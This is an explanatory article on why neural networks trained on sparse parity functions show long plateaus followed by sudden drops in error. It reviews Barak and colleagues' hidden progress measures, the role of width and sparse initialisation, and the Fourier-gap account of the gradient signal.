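# Hidden progress measures in sparse parity learning

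## What is a sparse parity, and what happens when a network learns one?

A sparse parity is a yes-or-no function of a string of bits. Its answer depends only on whether an odd or even number of a few particular bits are on. Computer scientists have long used parities as a standard example of a function that is easy to write down but hard to learn from data. Neural networks can learn sparse parities, but for most of training they predict no better than chance, with no visible trend, and then their error falls to nearly zero within a short stretch.

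The long flat stretch is called the *plateau*, and the short stretch is called the *drop*. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), by Barak, Edelman and colleagues, began the study of what happens during the plateau. They trained many kinds of network on the task and reported that some quantities computed from the weights and gradients change steadily while performance appears not to change. They call such a quantity a *progress measure*, meaning a number computed from the state of training that carries information about the time left until the network solves the task. A quantity can change before the drop without predicting its timing, and can predict its timing without helping to cause it, so each claim needs its own evidence.

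### The task

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) uses a light bulb to describe the problem. There are n switches, and k of them control the bulb. Flipping any one of those k toggles the bulb, whatever the positions of the others. A learner sees many random settings of the switches, each with the state of the bulb, and has to work out which switches control it.

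In symbols, the input is a string $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ whose bits are independently +1 or -1 with equal probability. There is a fixed but unknown set S of k relevant positions, the *support*, and the label is the product of the bits at those positions:

$$y = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

The (n, k)-sparse parity task is to predict y from x. Some papers describe the same problem with bits written as 0 and 1, where the label is 1 when an odd number of the relevant bits are 1. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses this version with 20 bits, 17 of which are distractors.

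Suppose n = 4, S = {1, 2, 3}, and a learner guesses {1, 2, 4}. Two of its three positions are correct. The table lists the eight inputs with $x_1 = +1$. Flipping $x_1$ flips both the label and the guess, so the other eight inputs give the same last column.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Label $x_1x_2x_3$ | Guess $x_1x_2x_4$ | Label × guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
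| +1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| +1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | -1 |
| +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | +1 |
| +1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 |
| +1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | -1 |
| +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| +1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The last column sums to zero, so the guess agrees with the label exactly half the time. Multiplying the label by the guess gives $x_1^2 x_2^2 x_3 x_4$, which reduces to $x_3 x_4$ because any bit squared is 1. Since $x_3$ and $x_4$ are independent coin flips, their product averages to zero. For any n and k, the positions shared by the guess and S cancel in the same way, and the product of the remaining bits averages to zero unless the guess is exactly S, in which case no bits remain.

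A guess with two of the three positions correct scores no better than a guess with none. In most learning problems, a partly correct guess does better than a completely wrong one. If the label were the majority vote of three bits, for example, any one of them would predict it 75% of the time, and a learner could find the relevant bits one by one. With a parity of three bits, no single bit or pair of bits is correlated with the label.

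### How a network trains on it

The simplest networks in this literature have two layers. The first contains r *neurons*, where r is the network's *width*. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the input bits, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, the *activation*. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The second layer uses its own weights to combine the neurons' outputs into a single number f(x), whose sign is the prediction.

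Training starts from random weights. At each step, the training program takes a random *batch* of B labelled examples and computes the gradient, which lists how fast the average loss over the batch changes as each weight changes. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The *learning rate* sets the size of the move. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) because the batches are random. The *convergence time* is the number of steps until the network solves the task.

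On sparse parities, accuracy and loss both usually stay flat, even though loss can fall before accuracy rises. Accuracy is the share of predictions with the right sign. The hinge loss, which Barak and colleagues used for their training curves, is $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$, so it shrinks as f(x) moves towards the correct side of zero, even before f(x) gets there.

In *online training*, every step uses fresh examples, so the network has no fixed set to memorise. *Fixed-dataset training* reuses one finite set of examples. A network may then fit that set early but generalise to new examples only much later, which is called *grokking*. The main results of Barak and colleagues concern online training.

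### Few examples, many queries

Very little data is enough to identify the support. For n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible supports. A wrong candidate matches the label of a random example half the time, so each new example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 20 examples, the expected number of wrong candidates left is 19,599 divided by $2^{20}$, or about 0.02. In general, the number of examples needed grows like k log n.

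But that method can take a lot of computation because it checks every candidate. For fixed k, the number of candidates grows roughly as $n^k$. At n = 50, there are 19,600 candidates for k = 3 and about 15.9 million for k = 6.

A learner that sees only noisy averages has essentially no shortcut. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, describes the standard model of such a learner. The learner submits a *statistical query*, made up of a tolerance τ and a function of an example and its label, and gets back some number within τ of the function's true average. It never sees individual examples. When the input distribution is known, as it is here, the only useful part of a query is a correlation between the label and some function of the bits.

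Different parities have zero correlation with one another, so the squared correlations of any one function (with values between -1 and 1) with all of them add up to at most 1. With τ = 0.1, at most 100 candidates can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with the function in the query. For every other candidate, zero is a valid reply. A reply of zero therefore eliminates at most 100 of the 19,600 candidates, and a learner that keeps getting zeros needs about 196 queries. The general theorem in Reyzin's survey has a somewhat weaker constant. It gives a bound of $(d\tau^2 - 1)/2$ queries for d mutually uncorrelated candidates, which is 98 queries for k = 3 and more than 79,000 for k = 6. Barak and colleagues state the bound for T queries as $T/\tau^2 \geq \Omega(n^k)$, meaning that the left side must grow at least as fast as $n^k$.

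This matters for neural networks because a gradient is a list of averages over a batch, one for each weight. A batch of B examples estimates an average to within roughly $1/\sqrt{B}$, so a finer tolerance requires more data. Edelman and colleagues turn the query bound into a trade-off between network size, training steps, gradient precision and probability of success. If the network is too small, the training too short and the gradients too coarse for the number of possible supports, then for at least one support the weights will very probably follow a path that does not depend on the support. Their proof allows an adversary to choose the gradient noise within the tolerance, whereas ordinary sampling noise is not adversarial. Barak and colleagues also mention that SGD with very precise gradients, on a network built for the purpose, can get around the bound. For standard networks and realistic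 batches, though, $n^k$ is the natural benchmark, and SGD can come close to it in theory. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) proves that a variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient entry needs about $n^{k-1}$ examples, or about $n^k$ queries, since each example counts as n.

Gaussian elimination, a well-known method for solving linear systems, can find the support without averaging over examples or doing the $n^k$ search. In 0/1 notation, each labelled example is a linear equation stating that the relevant bits add up to the label modulo 2. About n examples give enough equations to solve for the support in about $n^3$ operations, whatever the value of k. This is more data than k log n.

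Elimination also depends on correct labels, because it adds equations together and their errors accumulate. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman calculate that if a quarter of the labels are wrong, the sum of s labels is wrong with probability $1/2 - (1/2)^{s+1}$. For s = 10 that is 49.95%, so the sum provides almost no information. The query bound, by contrast, is the same with and without noise, according to *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021). *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm learns noisy k-sparse parities in a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than k. Several cryptographic schemes rely on the conjecture that no such algorithm exists.

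### What happened when Barak and colleagues trained networks

Given all this, it was not obvious that ordinary networks with ordinary random initial weights would learn sparse parities in reasonable time. Barak and colleagues found that they do, across a wide range of designs. Their fifteen main configurations included:

- two-layer networks of width 10, 100 and 1,000, with either ReLU activations or activations that raise their input to the k-th power;
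- networks with a single neuron and an oscillating activation, such as a sine wave or a zigzag;
- the *PolyNet*, which multiplies k linear functions of the input.

The experiments covered every configuration with n = 10, 20 and 30, k = 2, 3 and 4, and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024 in powers of two, using three kinds of random initialisation and three loss functions. A combination counted as a success if, for at least one of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 trials reached 100% accuracy on a test batch of 8,192 strings. Every combination succeeded within 100,000 steps.

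Success in five out of 25 runs at the best of four learning rates is a lenient criterion. Meeting it shows that SGD can find the support under almost any standard setup, but not that it does so reliably. Success rates were much higher with large enough batches. Three further configurations met the criterion only with batches of at least 16. Two were networks with just enough neurons to represent the parity, and the third was a small Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. The Transformer also needed Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

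The paper's best-known training curves are for n = 50 and k = 3, in eight setups ranging from a single sinusoidal neuron to the Transformer. The error typically stays near 50% for a long time and then drops sharply. In some of the two-layer networks it falls in steps instead, apparently because different neurons learn the relevant bits at different times.

Near-chance accuracy on the plateau means more here than it would on most tasks. An efficient procedure, due to Goldreich and Levin and to Kushilevitz and Mansour, can extract the exact support from any classifier that beats chance by a fixed margin. The support could therefore be recovered from the predictions of a network with 55% accuracy, but not from those of a network on the plateau.

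Some networks learn without a plateau. In two-layer networks of width 100 and 1,000 with the k-th-power activation, error fell steadily from the start. This effect was stronger at larger widths and batch sizes, but ReLU networks plateaued at every batch size. Barak and colleagues left the reason as an open question.

A ReLU network of width 100 still learned the (50, 3) parity, as measured on clean test data, when 49% of its training labels were flipped at random. Training took far longer when batches were small and the noise was heavy. Because Gaussian elimination would fail with this many wrong labels, it is very unlikely that the network is carrying it out.

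The plateau lasts longer for larger n and k. On small problems, the convergence time grew roughly as $n^{ck}$, where c is a small constant that depends on the architecture. More detailed measurements, using medians over 1,000 runs for n from 10 to 40 and k from 2 to 8, follow a power law for small n. This scaling is the basis for the claim in the paper's subtitle that SGD learns parities "near the computational limit". However, counting steps understates the work, because each SGD step computes an average for every weight and so amounts to more than one query. For larger n, at a constant learning rate, the exponent also increases, and the convergence time departs from the $n^k$ benchmark.

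The drop comes sooner when k, the number of bits the label depends on, is smaller. This happens even though the initial weights are spread over all n bits and nothing in most of these networks favours functions of only a few bits.

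## Is the network searching at random during the plateau?

One simple explanation for a flat training curve is that the network is searching at random. Partly correct guesses score no better than chance, so perhaps the gradient contains nothing useful until the weights happen to land on the answer. Random batches would then move the weights blindly, and the curve would drop when the weights hit the support by luck. Barak and colleagues tested this explanation against the alternative of steady hidden progress.

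Other writers have proposed something similar for grokking. *Grokking Grokking* (2022), a blog post, describes a network that first reaches the set of weights that fit its training data, then drifts across that set in a random walk driven by gradient noise. Kozyrev (2024), in *How to explain grokking*, models the delay as Brownian motion, the random movement of a particle in a fluid. Both accounts concern networks that have already fitted a training set, so evidence from online training, which has no fixed training set, doesn't settle whether they are right.

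### What a memoryless search predicts

The simplest random search for a (50, 3) parity draws one of the 19,600 possible triples at each step, tests it, and forgets the result. The chance of success at every step is p = 1/19,600. If T is the step at which the search succeeds, then

$$P(T > t) = (1 - p)^t$$

These finishing times follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 1/p, or 19,600 steps. The standard deviation is almost as large, so the times vary widely. The single most likely finishing time is the first step.

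The distribution is also *memoryless*. A search that has already failed 10,000 times still has an expected wait of 19,600 steps, the same as at the start. Nothing about its current state can indicate how much time is left, so it has no hidden progress to measure.

An observer can test this without looking inside the network. The chance of finishing within 1% of the mean time, or 196 steps, is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{19{,}600}\right)^{196} \approx 0.01$$

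So about 1% of runs should finish in less than 1% of the mean time, and about 9.5% in less than a tenth of it. These percentages hardly depend on p as long as the mean is many steps long, so it matters little whether one SGD step amounts to several guesses or only a small fraction of steps amount to a guess.

### What the convergence times look like

Barak and colleagues looked at the convergence times of a million training runs. A memoryless search would have produced about 10,000 successes within the first 1% of the mean time, but they found none. The chance of this happening with a memoryless search is about $e^{-10{,}000}$.

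This rules out memoryless search, but not a random walk in which the weights have to travel far from their starting point to reach a solution. Such a walk typically needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the distance, and it very rarely arrives much sooner. It would therefore show no early successes either, even if the gradient contained no information about the support.

Barak and colleagues also trained networks repeatedly from the same initial weights, using different random batches each time. The convergence time depended mostly on the initial weights and only a little on the batches. If batch noise were carrying the weights to the solution, changing the batches should have changed the convergence time a lot. This result is stronger evidence against a random walk than the lack of early successes.

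A random-search explanation would also have to account for why the drop comes sooner when k is small. A blind search over all subsets of 50 bits would have about $10^{15}$ candidates whether the true support had three members or twenty.

Convergence times at large n also scale differently from random guessing. The number of triples grows from 120 at n = 10 to 1,140 at n = 20 and 9,880 at n = 40. The first doubling of n corresponds to a power law with exponent 3.25 and the second to one with exponent 3.12, so the exponent for random guessing falls slowly towards 3, whereas in the experiments it rose. This is weaker evidence than the other results, because the rise could have several causes. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, suggest that one cause may be that SGD with a constant learning rate uses weak correlations less efficiently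 than a procedure that explicitly averages them. They propose larger batches or a shrinking learning rate as possible remedies.

### How little the definition of a progress measure requires

After arguing against memoryless search, Barak and colleagues define its opposite, search with a progress measure. Let $\theta_t$ be the state of training at step t and T the convergence time. A function ρ of the state is a progress measure if $\rho(\theta_t)$ depends statistically on the time left, $T - t$.

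This requirement is very weak. The paper's example is an exhaustive search that tries candidates in a fixed order and counts how many it has tried. For the (50, 3) parity, if the support is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, the expected time left falls from about 9,800 steps at the start to about 4,800 after 10,000 failures. The counter is therefore a progress measure, even though it would advance in the same way for any two supports that both come late in the list. It tracks how many candidates the search has eliminated, which is not evidence that anything resembling the answer is forming.

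The definition of a progress measure is so weak that the finishing times nearly guarantee that one exists. In online training with plain SGD and a constant learning rate, only the weights carry over from one step to the next. If no function of the weights contained information about the time left, the chance of finishing would be the same at every step before the drop, and the finishing times would follow a geometric distribution. They don't, so some function of the weights must contain that information. This argument doesn't identify the function, and an observer might need to know the support to compute it.

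Barak and colleagues used their measures only to show that SGD on the plateau is not a memoryless search. A measure can pass the test without rising steadily or accurately forecasting the drop, and passing does not mean that changing the measure would change when the drop comes. The quantities they recorded inside the network are more interesting than a step counter because they reveal something about the relevant weights, not because they satisfy the definition.

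### Does a wider network search faster?

If the network is searching at random, a wider network should also learn faster. Suppose each of r neurons runs an independent memoryless search with probability p of success at each step, and the network succeeds as soon as one of them does. The chance that all r fail at a given step is $(1-p)^r$, so for small p the chance of success is about rp and the mean time falls by a factor of r. A thousand neurons would cut 19,600 steps to about 20.

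Computer scientists have studied this effect in other randomised algorithms. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, consider several copies of an algorithm that run independently until the fastest one finishes. They work out the case where every run needs at least $x_0$ steps, followed by a memoryless wait with mean 1/λ. With r copies, the speed-up is

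$$G_r = \frac{x_0 + 1/\lambda}{x_0 + 1/(r\lambda)}$$

If $x_0$ is zero, this equals r. If $x_0$ is positive, the speed-up cannot exceed $1 + 1/(\lambda x_0)$. In one of their examples, the minimum is 100 steps and the further wait averages 1,000. Running a hundred copies is then 10 times as fast as running one, and the speed-up cannot exceed 11 times with any number of copies. *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction* (2024) likewise notes that a fully proportional speed-up has been proved only for exponential waiting times with no minimum.

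Barak and colleagues trained networks of up to three million neurons, with 1,000 runs per setting. They did not see an r-fold speed-up. Extra width mainly made convergence times more consistent across runs.

Three million is about 150 times the number of triples among 50 bits, so independent guessing on that problem would have finished almost at once. The result counts against the idea that each neuron makes its own random guesses during training, though it isn't fully independent of the earlier evidence, because if single runs never finish early, running many copies and keeping the fastest can't give an r-fold speed-up. Neurons in one network also interact, since the second layer adds up their outputs and they all train on the same loss. These interactions could hide part of a speed-up that separate searches would have shown.

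### When width does buy luck

A year later, Edelman and colleagues, a group that included all but one of the earlier paper's authors, described width as a form of *parallel search*. This search is over initial weights, and random initialisation completes it before the first training step. It is therefore different from a random search during the plateau, which the width experiments had counted against.

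Their theory uses *sparse initialisation*, in which each first-layer neuron starts with s randomly chosen weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, though all the weights can change afterwards. When s is larger than k, a neuron is lucky if the s weights that start at 1 include the whole support, which happens with probability roughly $(s/n)^k$. A lucky neuron can identify the support from about $s^{k-1}$ examples instead of $n^{k-1}$, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

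For example, when n = 100 and k = 4, roughly one neuron in 16 is lucky with s = 50. With s = 10, only about one in 10,000 is lucky, but a lucky neuron needs about 1/125 as many examples. A network can therefore learn from less data if it is wide enough to contain some of these rare neurons. The full theorem, which applies to even k, requires a width of about $(n/s)^k$ and a dataset of about $(s/k)^{k-1} n^2 \log n$. If s is a fixed fraction of n, the width doesn't need to grow with n, but the dataset grows roughly as $n^{k+1}$. Keeping s constant instead reduces the dataset's growth to $n^2 \log n$ but requires the width to grow as $n^k$.

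A second theorem covers s smaller than k, where a lucky neuron starts with s of the relevant bits and no irrelevant ones, leaving k − s bits to find. The required width is about $(n/k)^s$ and the dataset size about $(n/k)^{k-s-1}$. This result is less complete because it shows only that one gradient step produces a small subnetwork that approximates the parity. It doesn't prove that further training will make the whole network converge to it.

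Edelman and colleagues then tested the trade-off in about 200,000 training runs of two-layer ReLU networks. They used n from 50 to 300, k = 3 and 4, widths from 10 to 100,000, and datasets of 100 to a million examples, and did some runs with fresh data. They ran each combination 50 times for up to 100,000 steps and counted a run as successful if its test error fell to 10% or less. They compared ordinary initial weights, which are spread over all n bits, with a 2-sparse version in which each neuron starts with two nonzero weights.

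Wider networks succeeded more often across the grid, apart from small dips within sampling error, such as one from 98% to 96%. At some dataset sizes, increasing the width raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Wider networks also converged in fewer steps. Sparse initialisation helped further, and for large enough n it worked in some cases where ordinary initialisation no longer did. More data did not always help. In some settings, as the dataset grew, the success rate rose, fell, and then rose again, and the paper does not explain why.

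In the 2-sparse case, luck can depend strongly on width. For n = 50 and k = 3, three of the 1,225 pairs of bits lie inside the support, so about one neuron in 408 starts with two relevant bits. A network of width 10 has a 2.4% chance of containing such a neuron, and a network of width 1,000 has a 91% chance.

In a smaller experiment that looked for the lucky neurons directly, Edelman and colleagues trained a 2-sparse network of width 100 on a (50, 5) parity with fresh data. They kept only the five neurons with the largest weights at the end, reset those weights to their initial values, and retrained the five neurons alone on several new random sequences of examples. The small network's error started high but fell quickly. Most five-neuron networks with newly drawn initial weights did not learn as fast. The advantage was therefore present in the initial weights and persisted when the data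 changed, which fits the earlier finding that convergence time depends mainly on initialisation.

### Do the two papers conflict?

Their conclusions about width sound opposed, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Width experiments of Barak and colleagues | Main experiments of Edelman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Fresh examples at every step | Mostly a fixed dataset |
| Initial weights | Spread over all n bits | Spread over all n bits, or 2-sparse |
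| Largest width | 3 million | 100,000 |
| Runs per setting | 1,000 | 50 |
| Main question | Does training become r times faster? | Does training succeed within 100,000 steps? |

The findings don't directly contradict each other, since width can help everywhere without making training r times faster. The difference in data probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. With a fixed dataset, further passes over the same examples don't reduce the sampling error in the gradient. A neuron whose useful signal is smaller than that error may never learn, so success can depend on whether the network contains a neuron with an unusually strong signal. With fresh examples, the errors tend to cancel over time and an ordinary neuron can eventually learn, so width mainly affects how soon the network learns.

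How much width helps also depends on initialisation. Under 2-sparse initialisation, a few neurons have a large head start and most have none, so a wider network is much more likely to include a fast one. If ordinary initial weights make neurons more alike, the fastest of three million will not be much faster than the fastest of a thousand, but its speed will be more predictable, which would explain why width reduced the variation between runs. None of a million runs succeeded early, which also suggests that very fast starts are rare or nonexistent under ordinary initialisation. Sparse initialisation can't fully explain the benefit of width, though, because Edelman and colleagues saw width compensate for small datasets under ordinary initialisation too.

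Singh and colleagues formalize a related idea. They argue that the useful resource is *effective width* rather than the number of neurons. Effective width is the number of independent functions needed to approximate all the neurons' outputs to a given accuracy, so neurons that nearly duplicate combinations of others add little to it. For sparse parity, they estimate that the support becomes detectable when effective width times the number of fresh examples reaches $n^{k-1}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The estimate assumes, as an approximation, that information from successive batches adds up even though the weights change between them.

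Singh and colleagues ran small experiments, with k = 3 and at most 11 bits. On a 10-bit problem, greater effective width kept shortening the time needed to fit the training data, but past a certain point it stopped shortening the time needed to predict new examples. That is consistent with millions of extra neurons bringing only a limited benefit, although they did not test networks anywhere near that size.

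The reconciliation is therefore plausible but incomplete. Edelman and colleagues say that neither their theory nor their experiments are fine-grained enough to determine how the smallest workable dataset shrinks as width grows. Without knowing that relationship, we can't tell how much of width's benefit in ordinary networks comes from lucky initial weights.

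## Where does the hidden learning signal come from?

If SGD is not searching at random during the plateau, its gradients must contain some information about the support. This is puzzling, because a guess with only some of the right bits does no better than chance. Barak and colleagues explain that a neuron at the start of training computes a cruder function than a parity, and this function correlates weakly with many parities at once. Those correlations make the gradient slightly larger for relevant weights than for irrelevant ones. This difference is the *Fourier gap*.

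### The gradient of a single neuron

The simplest case is one ReLU neuron with no bias and all n weights equal to 1, where n is odd. Its output is

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n)$$

One such neuron cannot represent a parity, but its gradient is enough to identify the parity's support. Barak and colleagues use the *correlation loss*, $-y f(x)$, which falls as the output agrees more strongly with the label.

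A small change in the weight $w_i$ affects the output only if the neuron is active, meaning that the sum is positive. In that case the output changes at the rate $x_i$. The gradient on one example is therefore $-y x_i$ if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. The *population gradient* is the average of this over all possible inputs:

$$g_i = -\mathbb{E}[\,y\, x_i\, h(x)\,], \qquad h(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 + \dots + x_n > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

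The label y is the product of the bits in S. If position i is relevant, $x_i$ appears twice in $y x_i$ and cancels, which leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If position i is irrelevant, nothing cancels, and $y x_i$ is a product of k + 1 bits. So

$$g_i = \begin{cases} -\mathbb{E}\big[h(x) \prod_{j \in S \setminus \{i\}} x_j\big] & \text{if } i \in S \\[4pt] -\mathbb{E}\big[h(x) \prod_{j \in S \cup \{i\}} x_j\big] & \text{if } i \notin S \end{cases}$$

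Each of these averages is a *Fourier coefficient* of h, which is the correlation between h and the parity of some set T of positions:

$$\hat h(T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[h(x) \prod_{j \in T} x_j\Big]$$

The *order* of a coefficient is the number of positions in T. Apart from the minus sign, the gradient is a coefficient of order k − 1 at a relevant position and of order k + 1 at an irrelevant one.

The function h is a shifted and scaled majority vote, $h(x) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Maj}(x)$, where Maj(x) is +1 if most of the bits are +1 and -1 otherwise. The constant has no correlation with any parity of one or more bits, so the coefficients of h on these parities are half those of majority. Reordering the bits doesn't change the majority, so its coefficient on a parity depends only on how many bits the parity contains. The population gradient therefore has one value for all relevant weights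 and one for all irrelevant weights. If these values differ in size, the gradient identifies the support.

The general definition allows for functions that do not treat all positions alike. A function h has a Fourier gap of γ at S if

$$|\hat h(S^-)| \;\geq\; |\hat h(S^+)| + \gamma$$

for every set $S^-$ made by removing one position from S and every set $S^+$ made by adding one.

The gap exists because the neuron switches on and off. A linear neuron has h(x) = 1 on every input, so the population gradient is zero at every position when k is at least 2. A ReLU neuron receives a gradient only from the inputs that activate it. On those inputs, +1 is more common than -1, so the bits are no longer independent coin flips.

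### A five-bit example

Suppose n = 5 and S = {1, 2}, so the label is $y = x_1 x_2$. Of the 32 possible inputs, 16 have a positive sum and activate the neuron. For the relevant weight $w_1$, the product $y x_1$ reduces to $x_2$. For the irrelevant weight $w_3$, $y x_3$ is $x_1 x_2 x_3$. The table shows the sum of each product over the active inputs.

| Bits equal to -1 | Number of inputs | Sum of $x_2$ | Sum of $x_1 x_2 x_3$ |
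|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | -1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | -2 |
| Total | 16 | 6 | -2 |

Dividing the totals by 32 gives coefficients of 0.1875 and -0.0625 for h. The corresponding coefficients of majority are twice as large, 0.375 for order 1 and -0.125 for order 3. The gradient therefore has magnitude 0.1875 at the two relevant positions and 0.0625 at the three irrelevant ones, so the Fourier gap is 0.125.

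With a learning rate of 1, one SGD step on the population gradient raises the two relevant weights from 1 to 1.1875 and lowers the three irrelevant ones to 0.9375. The neuron still does not compute $x_1 x_2$, but its two largest weights are now the relevant ones.

### How many examples the gap requires

In practice, SGD uses only a batch average of the gradient. If every entry of that average is within γ/2 of its population value, the k largest entries are still the relevant ones. An average over B examples has an error of about $1/\sqrt{B}$, so B must be of order $1/\gamma^2$, times a factor of log n because all n entries must be accurate at once.

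For the five-bit example, $1/\gamma^2$ is 64, which is more than the number of possible inputs, so the count is informative only for longer strings. Majority has an exact formula. Its even-order coefficients are zero, and for odd m a coefficient of order m has magnitude

$$\frac{\binom{(n-1)/2}{(m-1)/2}}{\binom{n-1}{m-1}} \cdot \frac{\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}}{2^{n-1}}$$

For even k, the gradient at a relevant position is therefore (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as at an irrelevant one. In the example this ratio is 3. When n is much larger than k, the gradient at an irrelevant position is negligible, so the gap is nearly as large as the gradient at a relevant position.

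| n | k | Relevant gradient | Irrelevant gradient | Gap | 1/gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 64 |
| 51 | 2 | 0.0561 | 0.00115 | 0.0550 | 331 |
| 101 | 2 | 0.0398 | 0.00040 | 0.0394 | 644 |
| 51 | 4 | 0.00115 | 0.000073 | 0.00107 | 869,000 |
| 101 | 4 | 0.00040 | 0.000012 | 0.00039 | 6,590,000 |

Barak and colleagues prove that majority's gap is at least $0.03\,(n-1)^{-(k-1)/2}$ when n is at least 4k. The gap therefore shrinks like $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, and the number of examples grows like $n^{k-1}$. In the table, doubling n roughly doubles the count for k = 2 and multiplies it by 7.6 for k = 4, close to the factor of 8 expected from $n^{k-1}$.

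This signal is very weak. For n = 51 and k = 4, the gradient needs hundreds of thousands of examples, while checking every possible support against individual examples would take only about 24. But a learner that uses only averages can't do much better than the gradient, since $n^{k-1}$ examples amount to about $n^k$ queries.

### From the gap to a trained network

Picking out the largest gradient entries is not the same as training a network. Barak and colleagues therefore prove a convergence theorem for two-layer ReLU networks with the hinge loss. Its conditions are:

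- k is even, n is odd, and n is at least of order $k^4 \log(nk/\epsilon)$, where ε is the target loss;
- every first-layer weight starts at +1 or -1 at random, and the neurons come in pairs that differ only in the sign of their second-layer weight, so the network's initial output is zero;
- the width is at least of order $2^k k \log(k/\epsilon)$;
- each batch contains at least of order $n^k \log(n/\epsilon)$ fresh examples;
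- the first layer takes one step and then stays fixed, while the second layer continues to train.

The network then reaches an expected loss of at most ε in a number of steps polynomial in n, k, the width and 1/ε.

The proof starts from the gradient derived above. Because the initial output is zero, the hinge loss has the same gradient as the correlation loss. Replacing the all-ones weights with random signs changes the signs of the gradient entries but not their sizes, so every neuron has majority's Fourier gap. The first step also applies *weight decay*, which shrinks weights towards zero. The decay is strong enough to erase the initial first-layer weights, leaving each neuron with a multiple of its gradient.

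In some neurons, the relevant weights now all have the same size and sign, and the irrelevant ones are much smaller. These neurons respond almost entirely to the sum of the relevant bits. The parity depends only on that sum, so $k$ such neurons with different biases can produce it if the second layer combines them correctly. SGD can reliably find the right combination because the problem is convex. The width has to grow like $2^k$ because each neuron has about a $1/2^k$ chance of getting random signs that suit this construction.

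The batch size is $n^k$, although $n^{k-1}$ examples are enough to identify the support. After the first step, every irrelevant weight contains sampling error, and a neuron adds up nearly $n$ of these errors. Keeping their total small requires each weight to be about $\sqrt{n}$ times more accurate, which takes $n$ times as many examples.

For n = 51 and k = 4, the theorem's batch size of $n^k$ is about 6.8 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the main experiments use at most 1,024. Barak and colleagues point out that at the theorem's batch size, the correct positions emerge in a single SGD step. The theorem therefore proves that the initial gradient contains enough information to learn the parity, but it does not describe a long plateau during which training on small batches gradually separates the relevant weights from the rest.

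### What widens or closes the gap

For other activations, h is the derivative of the activation at the neuron's weighted sum. The derivative of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, and functions with jumps have noticeable correlations with parities of many bits. Barak and colleagues report that the mechanism is strongest for such sharp activations, even though smoother ones can make the parity easier to represent. They also calculated the gaps for sine activations in small cases and found them comparable to those for the majority function.

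An activation can be too smooth to give any signal. The derivative of $z^2$ is linear, so it has no correlation with a parity of two or more bits, and a two-layer network of squaring neurons has zero population gradient in its first layer for every k above 2. The lowest power that gives a signal is $z^k$. Its derivative has nonzero coefficients of order k − 1, as long as the relevant weights are nonzero, and its coefficients of order k + 1 are exactly zero. The number of examples needed to detect the signal still grows like $n^{k-1}$, as it does for majority. The gap between the coefficients is much larger than majority's, but the gradient on a single example also varies far more, by an amount that grows like $n^{(k-1)/2}$.

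Later layers can also supply a signal that a neuron lacks on its own. A three-layer network of squaring neurons can represent a four-bit parity as a parity of two-bit parities. Its first layer would receive no useful gradient if trained separately, but training all the layers together changes that gradient, because it then depends on how the later layers use the first layer's output. Barak and colleagues trained such networks with n up to 30 and k up to 4, and all ten runs in each setting succeeded within 20,000 steps. As a check, they also tried parities that the networks cannot represent, using two layers with k of 3 or more and three layers with k of 5 or more, and those runs failed.

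**Biases.** Flipping every bit of the input flips the majority vote, so its even-order coefficients are zero. If k is odd, k − 1 and k + 1 are both even, so the population gradient is zero at every position. The same symmetry affects any ReLU neuron without a bias, whatever its weights.

A bias can break the symmetry. Suppose n = 7 and k = 3, with all weights equal to 1 and a bias of -2, so the neuron is active only when at least five bits are +1. Its coefficients are 5/128 for order 2 and -3/128 for order 4, which gives a gap of about 0.016 between their magnitudes. The biases in the convergence theorem are too small to do this. They lie strictly between -1 and 1, and a sum of an odd number of ±1 terms has magnitude at least 1, so they never change whether a neuron is active at the start. This is why the theorem needs an even k. Experiments on odd k can avoid this limitation with suitable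 biases, and Barak and colleagues note that some variants of their setups fail without such biases.

**Label noise.** If each label flips independently with probability p, every average that involves the label is multiplied by 1 − 2p. The gap shrinks by the same factor, and the number of examples needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-2p)^2$. With 25% of labels flipped, the gap halves and the learner needs four times as many examples. With 49% flipped, it needs 2,500 times as many. The gap disappears only at p = 1/2, when the labels are pure noise. This fits the slow training that Barak and colleagues saw with heavy noise and small batches.

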